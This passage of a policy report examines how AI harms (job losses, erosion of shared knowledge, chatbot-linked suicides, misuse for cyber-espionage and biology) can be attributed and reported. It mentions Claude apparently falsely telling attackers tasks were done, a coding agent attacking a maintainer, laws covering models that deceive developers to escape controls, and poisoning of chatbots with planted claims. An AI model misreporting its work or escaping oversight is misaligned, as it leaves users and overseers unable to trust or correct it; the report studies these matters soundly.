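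Even if AI were responsible for the whole 19 per cent gap, one unemployed person could conclude little about why they had no job. To illustrate with assumed figures, suppose 100 young people trained for exposed occupations, and 20 of them would have been without work anyway because they were studying, ill or between jobs. If AI reduces the employment of the other 80 by 19 per cent, about 65 have work and 35.2 per cent of the group do not. The attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without the cause, is 1 − 20/35.2, or about 43 per cent. AI has put about 15 people out of work, but it is probably not the reason any particular member of the group has no job.

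The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Without work anyway | Fall in employment caused by AI | Without work in total | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 35.2% | 43% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 27.6% | 28% |
| 30% | 19% | 43.3% | 31% |
| 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 63% |

The second row assumes that AI caused only half the gap. In the last row, AI would be the more likely explanation for an individual case. With a 19 per cent fall in employment, the fraction drops below half if more than about 16 per cent of the group would have been out of work anyway. The calculation also assumes that everyone who misses out on an exposed job stays out of work. Many evidently find another kind of work, so the true fraction is probably lower.

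### Blaming trade for what machines did

Voters do not calculate what share of job losses each cause explains, and they may blame a cause without good evidence. The political scientist Diana Mutz (2021) found that Americans tended to blame foreign trade for lost manufacturing jobs, although most economists gave automation a larger role. She also found that this mistake affected their views on trade.

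Nicole Wu (2022) found a similar pattern in a national survey from the 2016 US election. Workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to favour limits on immigration, even after she allowed for the usual explanations of those opinions. She argued that people blame foreigners for economic losses more readily than they blame machines. The survey cannot show what each worker blamed for their troubles, but the pattern is hard to explain if workers at risk from automation had correctly identified the threat.

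Industrial job loss has had large political effects. David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that areas of the United States more exposed to Chinese imports moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections. Voters there who blamed trade were at least partly right. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that workers in western Europe who were more vulnerable to being replaced by robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. Those parties mostly promised limits on immigration and trade, which would not have slowed the spread of robots.

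AI may turn out differently, because it is much more familiar to the public than industrial robots were. Many recent graduates already blame it for their trouble finding work, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026). If Lambert and Schindler are right, many of them are blaming a new technology for a change in where people work, which is the opposite of the mistake Mutz described.

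A mistaken belief of this kind could still produce support for limits on AI, just as people who link extreme weather to climate change are more likely to support climate policies. But support based on a disputed explanation for job losses is easy to attack, and an AI company could do it by quoting the New York Fed's figure.

### When employers name AI

The strongest reason to think people will trace lost jobs to AI is that employers have begun to tell them. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld 2026) recorded 75,321 cuts in November 2026, the highest November figure since 2022. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of them, or 28 per cent, according to the firm's figures in *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). Over the first eleven months of the year, they cited it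 for 142,393 cuts, about 21 per cent of the total. Only market and economic conditions were cited for more cuts, at 155,638.

A layoff announcement has a date, a named company and identifiable victims. When the company also names AI, it takes the first step in attributing the job losses to AI, a step researchers have struggled to take using statistics. Technology firms are no longer the only ones making these announcements. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive, as saying that insurers and makers of consumer products now cite AI too, as part of long-term plans.

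Announced job cuts attributed to AI are still few for an economy of more than 150 million workers. US employers have laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month in recent years, and eleven months of announced AI cuts total less than a tenth of that. Announced cuts may also take several years or never happen. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Total announced cuts in 2026 were also 41 per cent lower than a year earlier.

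The counts also vary too much to be a reliable measure of displacement. Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026) reported that employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May. Together with the first-half total in Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026), the later figures imply fewer than 20,000 such cuts from July through October, then more than that in November alone. Employers are very unlikely to have stopped replacing people with AI in the summer and started again in the autumn. A few large announcements probably account for most of the variation.

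The reason a company gives for cutting jobs may not be the true one. A company with falling sales can look modern instead of weak by blaming AI. Shares of the shoemaker Allbirds rose about 600 per cent after it announced a move from footwear into AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026). Fabian Stephany, a labour researcher at the University of Oxford, suspects that companies use AI to "make good excuses", according to Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts As Layoffs Surge* (2026).

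Employers may be less willing to name AI where a false statement could have legal consequences. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers filing notice of a mass layoff whether automation, including AI, contributed. News reports that year found no employer that had answered yes.

Some announcements that blame AI for job cuts are true because the employer is cutting jobs to fund AI. In a statement issued with the April 2026 figures, Andy Challenger said that even if AI was not replacing individual jobs, it was replacing the money for them. CBS News reported that some technology firms said they were moving spending from labour to AI. A programmer dismissed for that reason has lost a job because of AI even though no AI does the work, so a law restricting the automation of tasks would not have helped.

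The announcements and the payroll evidence also concern different people. Announced cuts affect people who already have jobs, but in the ADP records the rate at which workers leave their jobs has fallen. The gap is among young people who were never hired, and layoff announcements don't include them. If the public learned about AI and work mainly from layoffs, it might therefore demand protection against dismissal, which could make employers even more reluctant to hire beginners.

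### Would the response come too late?

Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, criticises people in AI policy who expect a shocking event to make their proposals politically possible. He argues that job losses may never cause such a shock in time. Consulting and software firms would hire slightly fewer graduates each year, and new companies would create slightly fewer jobs, so no month would differ enough from the last to make headlines. The issue would become politically powerful only when many people had lost work or feared losing it, and by then it would be too late to prevent the job losses.

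The news coverage of 2026 counts against part of this argument. AI layoffs made headlines almost every month while US employment was still growing, so public attention has come before mass displacement. Leicht's description does fit the drop in hiring, which economists found only by searching millions of payroll records. People can also notice the problem early without agreeing on what to do, since even researchers disagree about how many jobs have been lost to AI.

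Leicht also predicts that if unemployment did rise, governments would turn to unions, employers and other established labour organisations to lead the response, rather than to the specialists who now advise on advanced AI. He regards this as a problem for those specialists, many of whom have poor relations with labour groups. It might help workers, because unions have members and bargaining rights, and the Hollywood writers' union has already won limits on AI. But unions mainly represent people who have jobs, and a graduate who has never been hired usually has no union and has no employer to strike against.

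Governments can at least help people without establishing why they lost their jobs. In most countries, a programmer replaced by AI gets the same unemployment benefits as one laid off because her employer lost a contract. Governments can also subsidise hiring beginners, which would help whether remote work or AI had made it harder for them to find work.

Aid that depends on why people lost their jobs can fail to reach those it is meant to help. In 1962 the United States created a programme for workers who had lost their jobs to imports, but required proof that a tariff reduction was the major cause. Officials did not approve any group of workers until 1969, and Congress relaxed the test in 1974. A fund reserved for victims of AI would face the same difficulty, and it would exclude nearly everyone who was never hired because of AI.

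Limits on automation are harder to adopt when people don't agree on what is causing job losses. A government that wanted to slow the replacement of workers, or tax the firms responsible, would have to show that AI was reducing employment and define which uses of AI the policy covered. It could offer benefits and hiring subsidies without settling these questions, so they are the more likely response, as flood relief has been to climate change.

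### Heavy losses, quickly measured and hard to explain

The harm from job displacement is moderately diffuse. Someone who loses a job, or starts a career years late, loses far more than the typical person does from a rise in food prices. But the losses are spread across thousands of employers, and most of the people whom firms would otherwise have hired don't know it. If displacement spread from beginners to experienced staff, it would harm more people, but the victims would be easier to identify and better able to organise.

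The delay is short compared with that of climate change. Economists reported the gap for young workers less than three years after ChatGPT's release, and payroll data can reveal a change within months. Agreement on the cause is taking longer, and a rule on automation depends on enough people accepting that automation is responsible.

Jobs that employers never offered are hard to attribute to AI, and it is disputed whether AI is responsible for them at all. Announced layoffs are easier to attribute because the employer is known and sometimes cites AI, though its explanation may be self-serving. Tracing the loss to a particular AI system or developer would usually require the employer's internal records. Job displacement therefore resembles climate change more in how hard individual losses are to explain than in how slowly they appear.

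## Can damage to shared knowledge and judgement register as an incident?

People who come to believe a falsehood, or gradually stop checking what they read, usually don't notice, unlike people who lose a job. Few will ever complain, so regulators who rely on reports of AI incidents may never hear of the damage.

The damage could happen in four ways. Chatbots could persuade people of claims whether or not the claims are true. People could lose skills by leaving tasks to AI. Machine-written answers and articles could crowd out reliable sources. People could also dismiss genuine evidence as fake because convincing fakes exist. Researchers have measured some part of each, but mostly in individuals and over short periods, so the effect on a whole society remains an inference.

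### Persuasion that does not depend on accuracy

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a person without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

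The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI shifted it by a further 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, which cut the checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

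The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation was also almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. Persuasive AI could leave people better informed if its claims were true, but if audiences cannot filter out false claims, accuracy depends on whoever builds and runs the model.

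The effect of a single conversation mostly wore off. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by about 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, but neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. The participants were paid volunteers who typically chatted for 14 minutes, far more attention than most voters give a campaign.

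Even these experiments could not show which people changed their minds because of AI. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, about 16.5 percentage points more than after talking to a human persuader. If they would otherwise have talked to a human, about a third of those who switched (16.5/48) did so because of AI, so any one of them would probably have switched anyway.

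### Skills that people stop practising

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants could consult the chatbot GPT-5 on twelve fraction problems before the researchers removed it without warning. They then solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, against 74 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers.

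The second experiment screened participants with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. On those figures, AI help accounts for about a fifth of the problems its users failed to solve alone (1 − 23/29). Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this difference may partly reflect the kind of people who chose each approach. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

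A fifteen-minute session on fractions cannot show whether people lose skills they already have. The main field evidence on that comes from a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4 per cent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: the study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two related measures did not fall significantly. A long-term loss of professional skill is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from this one disputed study.

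### Readers and contributors who go elsewhere

AI systems learn from reference works such as Wikipedia but give people less reason to visit them. In May 2024 Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, machine-written answers placed above the search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet made the feature standard. English traffic fell by 5.45 per cent relative to German and 4.82 per cent relative to French, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger.

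Fewer visitors could mean fewer editors and eventually worse articles, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured only traffic. Research on contributors is mixed. Activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, declined sharply after the release of ChatGPT, but Reddit's programming communities saw no comparable drop, according to research cited in *Good Question!* (2026). *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) found that engagement on English Wikipedia dipped when ChatGPT appeared, but found no long-term change in the pages where editors organise their work beyond that expected from changes in article editing.

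Volunteers also have to deal with what AI users send them. Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions made with the help of language models because so many were unacceptable, according to *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026).

Some of the pollution is deliberate. Gomez and colleagues describe the Pravda network, more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence that plant false claims for AI models to learn from. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's claims 33 per cent of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) asked different questions and found a rate of about 5 per cent. They concluded that chatbots cited these sites mainly where reliable coverage was scarce. If they are right, a decline in reliable sources would make chatbots easier to mislead.

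### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the fourth mechanism the "liar's dividend". Once people know that AI can fabricate a video, someone caught on a real one can claim it is fake.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the effect of falsely calling a politician's scandal misinformation, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. These false claims reduced opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points when participants read about the scandal, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. The claims made no significant difference when participants saw the scandal on video, and they did not reduce trust in the media.

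Video may now offer less protection against false claims that it is fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed participants a video of a politician in a potential scandal, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Participants who saw the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability higher than those who saw the apology. This may be partly because admitting guilt lowered the ratings.

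People outside experiments may not examine the evidence at all. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on a fabricated recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to order an attack on civilians. Most commenters distrusted it, but only 10.3 per cent of comments mentioned AI. Commenters mainly judged the recording by its source and whether it suited their politics, and they could reject a genuine recording on the same grounds.

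A commander on trial for war crimes could claim that someone had cloned his voice, and the court would have to spend time examining the evidence. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that such a claim can help a defendant even if the judges eventually reject it. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often this happens. Such a case may not involve any AI system, so there may be no model or developer to report.

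### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Whether officials would recognise such harms depends partly on the rules for deciding which reports matter. Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for this, based on existing AI laws and on practice in health, finance and other fields. An assessor takes each incident through them in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does any legal exclusion apply, for instance for military uses?
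3. Did a model assist with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal a model, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that assessors should treat them as a group?
5. Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country affected others?
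8. Was it a near miss that revealed a danger to other systems or countries?

The possible outcomes are escalation (governments should coordinate a response), an alert to share information, or no international action. A "yes" to the third question leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt yet. The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
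|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Claude | escalate | immediate danger |
| Sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok | escalate | severe once grouped |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | escalate | severe once grouped |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | escalate | grouped, international and irreversible |
| False claims planted by the Pravda network | escalate | grouped, international and irreversible |
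| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | alert | near miss |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | alert | warning sign without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | no action | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli military targeting with AI | no action | military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | no action | AI did not cause the harm |

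The espionage campaign was easy to classify from a single report because it had identifiable targets and investigators could see what AI had done in the sequence of events. Psychological harm was much harder to classify. Nobody could say whether a user would have broken down without one particular conversation, and no single conversation looked severe. Each case would have fallen below the threshold on its own. They reached it only because they had already been grouped under the fourth question.

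How the grouped cases reached it is not entirely clear. Gomez and colleagues say that the deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated on severity, but that neither scored above level 3 in any single category when they applied numerical definitions. Existing scales have no good measure of distress or lost dignity, and no rule for adding moderate harms in several categories together, so the verdict evidently depended on the assessors' judgement.

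The researchers picked ten well-known incidents to cover several kinds of risk, so the five escalations do not show how often the criteria would detect incidents in general. They also did not test a large sample of ordinary complaints, which would have shown how many false alarms the criteria raise. The same team designed the criteria, chose the cases and decided the right answers. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might reach different verdicts, and suggest exercises with outside participants.

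Grouping the reports also requires someone to have all of them. AI companies see most of the conversations, but they have the least reason to report a problem. Even their combined records would not have exposed the Russian campaigns, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered.

### Laws that wait for an event

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that results in a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies have two to fifteen days to report one, depending on the harm. Only the fundamental rights category could plausibly cover damage to shared knowledge and judgement. Gomez and colleagues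 object that a developer could not apply this category without first listing every relevant law and deciding what a breach of each would look like in its data.

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The fourth kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

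If one flaw in a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, California's casualty threshold would not apply, because the users died in 60 separate incidents. The law's catastrophic risks also cover only weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes by AI, and loss of control, so a harmful conversation would not fit. Under the EU Act, the company might have to report each death if it learned of it and accepted that its model had contributed, but the Act has no working procedure for adding the deaths together. EU rules for banks, by contrast, require firms to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause.

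If the same flaw instead left ten million people slightly more misinformed, neither law would clearly require a report. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of continuing harm, with no single incident to report, a standing condition.

California may soon change its definition of an incident, as executive order N-9-26 asks officials to recommend amendments. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that developers should have to report near misses, and events such as an autonomous cyberattack even if nobody is harmed. These changes would help with sudden dangers but would do less about the erosion of shared knowledge and judgement, because a company would still need an event to report.

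### Acting on an abnormal rate

If a rule escalated every continuing international harm, officials would get constant alerts and learn to ignore them. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that regulators set a tolerance for the rate of harm, as banks do for fraud losses. Companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and set a limit for each.

Suppose a regulator checks a random sample of 100,000 conversations about current affairs every week. The chatbot normally endorses a false claim in 500 of them, or 0.5 per cent. That count varies by chance from week to week, with a standard deviation of about 22 (√(100,000 × 0.005 × 0.995)). The regulator sets the tolerance at 570, which the count would exceed by chance only about once in a thousand weeks.

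| Week | All such conversations | False claims in sample | Estimated total | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 million | 500 | 100,000 | no |
| After use doubles | 40 million | 505 | 202,000 | no |
| After a faulty update | 40 million | 650 | 260,000 | yes |

In the second row, the total has doubled, but only because people use the chatbot more. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating a change in risk from growth in use and in press attention, as epidemiologists do with disease. California makes companies that test self-driving cars report collisions, and it records the miles they drive, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. Most AI harms have no equivalent measure of use to divide by. The total still matters to the people harmed, so a regulator would need to watch both the total and the rate.

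A slow decline is harder to detect than a faulty update. If the count rose by 1 per cent a week, it would pass 570 in the fourteenth week and reach about 839 after a year. But if the company compared each week only with the one before, the increases of five to eight would be well within random variation and might never trigger the alarm. The baseline therefore has to stay fixed, or at least change only when someone outside the company agrees.

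A fixed baseline can also make an existing problem look normal. If endorsing 100,000 false claims a week was already unacceptable, a tolerance built around that figure would allow it to continue, so the regulator would also need an absolute limit. Someone must also decide which claims are false, which is much more controversial than counting fraudulent bank transfers. Governments that want to suppress criticism could abuse a power to define political falsehoods.

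### When the people harmed have names

Most psychological harm to chatbot users is ongoing, but some of it can register as an incident, because some users have died and their families know which product they were using.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 per cent appeared unusually attached to the chatbot. The groups overlap. OpenAI gave no headcounts, but City AM's *ChatGPT* put the first group at about 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users and about 1.2 million people in each of the other two groups. Gomez and colleagues wrongly include suicidal thoughts in the 0.07 per cent, which understates the total.

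These are counts of people in apparent distress, and ChatGPT may have harmed some of them, helped others and made no difference to the rest. Nobody can calculate the share of cases attributable to ChatGPT without knowing how common such signs would be in similar people who did not use it. The counts are also uncertain. Clinicians who judged the chatbot's replies in such conversations agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI said an update had reduced unsuitable replies by 65 to 80 per cent, but this was its own measurement.

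The public debate began with individual cases. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot from the company Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, citing his long exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over suicides. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

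Companies and legislators responded within weeks of the Raine lawsuit. OpenAI said it would send conversations showing acute distress to models that follow its safety rules more consistently, and promised stronger protection for teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Garcia and Raine's father testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September. On 13 October California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. New York had passed a similar law in May.

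The lawsuits had many of the features Birkland expected of a focusing event. The deaths were rare and terrible, and most officials learned of them at the same time as the public. The transcripts showed which product the teenagers had used and how it had responded, although the companies could still dispute causation. A state senator had also already proposed a solution, SB 243, in January 2025, before Raine died. Campaigners against landmines had used survivors' testimony in much the same way.

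Identified victims can therefore turn part of a diffuse harm into a focusing event, but the resulting law tends to cover only that part. SB 243 deals mainly with suicide and children. It does little for an adult who has slowly adopted a delusion or stopped seeing friends, and it doesn't address chatbots that mislead voters. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

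One provision of SB 243 could reach further, because from July 2027 operators must report each year how often they have referred users to crisis services. Dividing these figures by the number of users would give the state a crude rate to monitor, though a rise might only mean that a chatbot had become better at recognising distress. OpenAI has acknowledged that warning signs can be spread across messages and become clear only over time, so a system that judges each message separately can miss the danger even within one person's conversations.

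### Rating the different forms of damage

| Form of damage | Diffuseness | Delay | Attributability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | high | minutes in an experiment, unknown in a population | good on average in experiments, poor elsewhere |
| Lost skills | high | probably years | weak outside experiments |
| Decline of reliable sources | high | months for traffic, probably years for quality | good for lost traffic, weak for lost knowledge |
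| Genuine evidence dismissed | high for public trust, low in a single trial | short in a single case | the liar is known, but there may be no AI system to blame |
| Chatbot-related deaths | low | months | the product is known, but its contribution is disputed |

In the first four rows, epistemic erosion is at least as diffuse as climate damage and harder to attribute. Climate scientists can compare today's temperatures with a long record from before most emissions, but nobody measured a society's ability to settle facts before chatbots arrived. Political polarisation and social media had also been damaging trust for years by then, and their effects would be hard to separate from AI's even with good data.

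The erosion of shared knowledge and judgement could still produce an event that everyone noticed. If a war crimes trial collapsed because the judges could no longer rely on genuine footage, the failure would have a specific date and identifiable victims. Governments could respond quickly with rules for authenticating evidence, perhaps by requiring cameras to digitally sign their recordings. Such rules would help courts, but they would not restore the skills, readers or trust lost elsewhere.

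## Do misuse incidents show clearly what AI contributed?

A cyberattack or a poisoning happens at a particular time and, unlike a weather disaster, has a culprit who intended it. Misuse therefore usually looks more like a sudden catastrophe than like climate change. But investigators may never identify the culprit. They may also be unable to tell whether AI made any difference, because people broke into computers, spread disease and faked photographs long before chatbots existed. It is easier to show that an attacker used AI than to show that the attack would have failed without it, but the case for restricting AI depends mostly on showing the second.

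### An espionage campaign with two disputed causes

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes an operation against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts and warned the affected organisations.

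The company said that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It also said with "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

Anthropic offered some evidence of how much of the work AI did. Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a person could have made them. It also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files and not just advising someone. Anthropic's summary of the case originally put the peak at thousands of requests per second, and the company corrected it the day after publication. This was a large error in the main evidence that the AI worked independently.

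Anthropic published no evidence linking the hackers to China. Its report did not explain how it had identified them or name any of their targets, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said he was not familiar with the report and objected to accusations made without evidence. Logan Graham of Anthropic later told Congress that the attackers had hidden their country of origin, so the company must have relied on evidence other than their apparent location, and outsiders cannot judge how good that evidence was.

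Security specialists complained that Anthropic had published no traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the computers it came from. Investigators normally publish these so that other organisations can check whether they were victims too. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out the omission and noted that few of the break-ins had succeeded, perhaps because Claude sometimes told the attackers it had completed tasks when it had not. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten legislators into regulating its open-source competitors out of existence. Anthropic may have had something to gain, but that does not show whether the attack took place as described.

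Anthropic could read its own records, but anyone else would have found it much harder to discover AI's role. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had concluded that another group it believed to be linked to China was using language models. The Stack reported that Volexity based this on the group's nonsensical decisions, the pace of its work and the variety of its campaigns, and warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it. If GTG-1002 had run a freely available model on its own computers, no company would have had such records.

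Even complete records would not show how much difference AI made. A well-funded group could have done much of the AI's work itself, so an AI that did 80 to 90 per cent of the work may have caused a smaller share of the break-ins. Suppose such a group could attack ten organisations by hand and get into two. With AI it attacks thirty and gets into four, a lower success rate because the AI is less careful. AI then accounts for two of the four break-ins, an attributable fraction of 50 per cent. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody outside the group could supply the real ones.

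### What Congress did about it

Two weeks after Anthropic disclosed the campaign, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called for a hearing on AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity. It also mentioned two bills the House had passed that month, one to renew cybersecurity grants to state and local governments and one to set up a task force on hackers backed by the Chinese state. Members had introduced both bills before the disclosure, and neither limited what an AI company could offer its customers. Committee chairman Andrew Garbarino said the answer to AI attacks was to use AI in defence.

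LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that the subcommittees considered no concrete legislative proposals at their 17 December hearing. Graham asked Congress for rapid government testing of models and a way for developers to share intelligence about threats. The senior Democrat on one subcommittee wanted to extend a law that protects companies when they report cyberattacks.

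This was a modest response, but the campaign was a poor focusing event. The public saw no damage and knew of no named victim. Anthropic had stopped the operation before anyone else heard of it. Such cases may also be becoming too common to attract attention. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group labels like GTG-1002 for Anthropic's later report on misuse, dated September 2026.

### Would a novice have succeeded without AI?

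Many researchers worry more about biological weapons, because a chatbot might give an untrained person skills that used to take years to learn. The largest public test of this idea so far is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

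The participants attempted five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that this comparison is weak evidence either way. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

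Other results were more favourable to AI. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 stages of the work, and in one task they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one, but it uses more of the data.

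The trial's estimates give the following attributable fractions:

| Estimate | Success with AI relative to without | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task, low end | 0.74 | none, since AI would be a hindrance |
| Typical task, central | 1.42 | just under 30% |
| Typical task, high end | 2.62 | 62% |
| All three core tasks, central | 1.32 | 24% |

The model's estimated ratio for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32. If the tasks were independent and each had a ratio of 1.42, the advantages would multiply to give a ratio of about 2.9, and AI would account for about 65 per cent of successes.

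Suppose the police arrest a novice who has released a pathogen, and find months of chatbot conversations on his laptop. If the central estimate for a typical task held for his whole project, the probability that he would have failed without AI would be just under 30 per cent. A lawyer for the chatbot's developer could accept everything in the transcripts and still argue that he would probably have succeeded anyway. But a government might think a law well worth passing if it would prevent about three in ten such attacks.

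The trial may also miss part of AI's effect, because the researchers gave everyone the tasks and paid them to attend. Elsewhere, a chatbot might encourage people to try who would otherwise never have started, an effect that no one could measure in a laboratory. If AI increased the number of people trying by half and made each of them 1.42 times as likely to succeed, there would be 2.13 times as many successes, and the attributable fraction would rise to 53 per cent.

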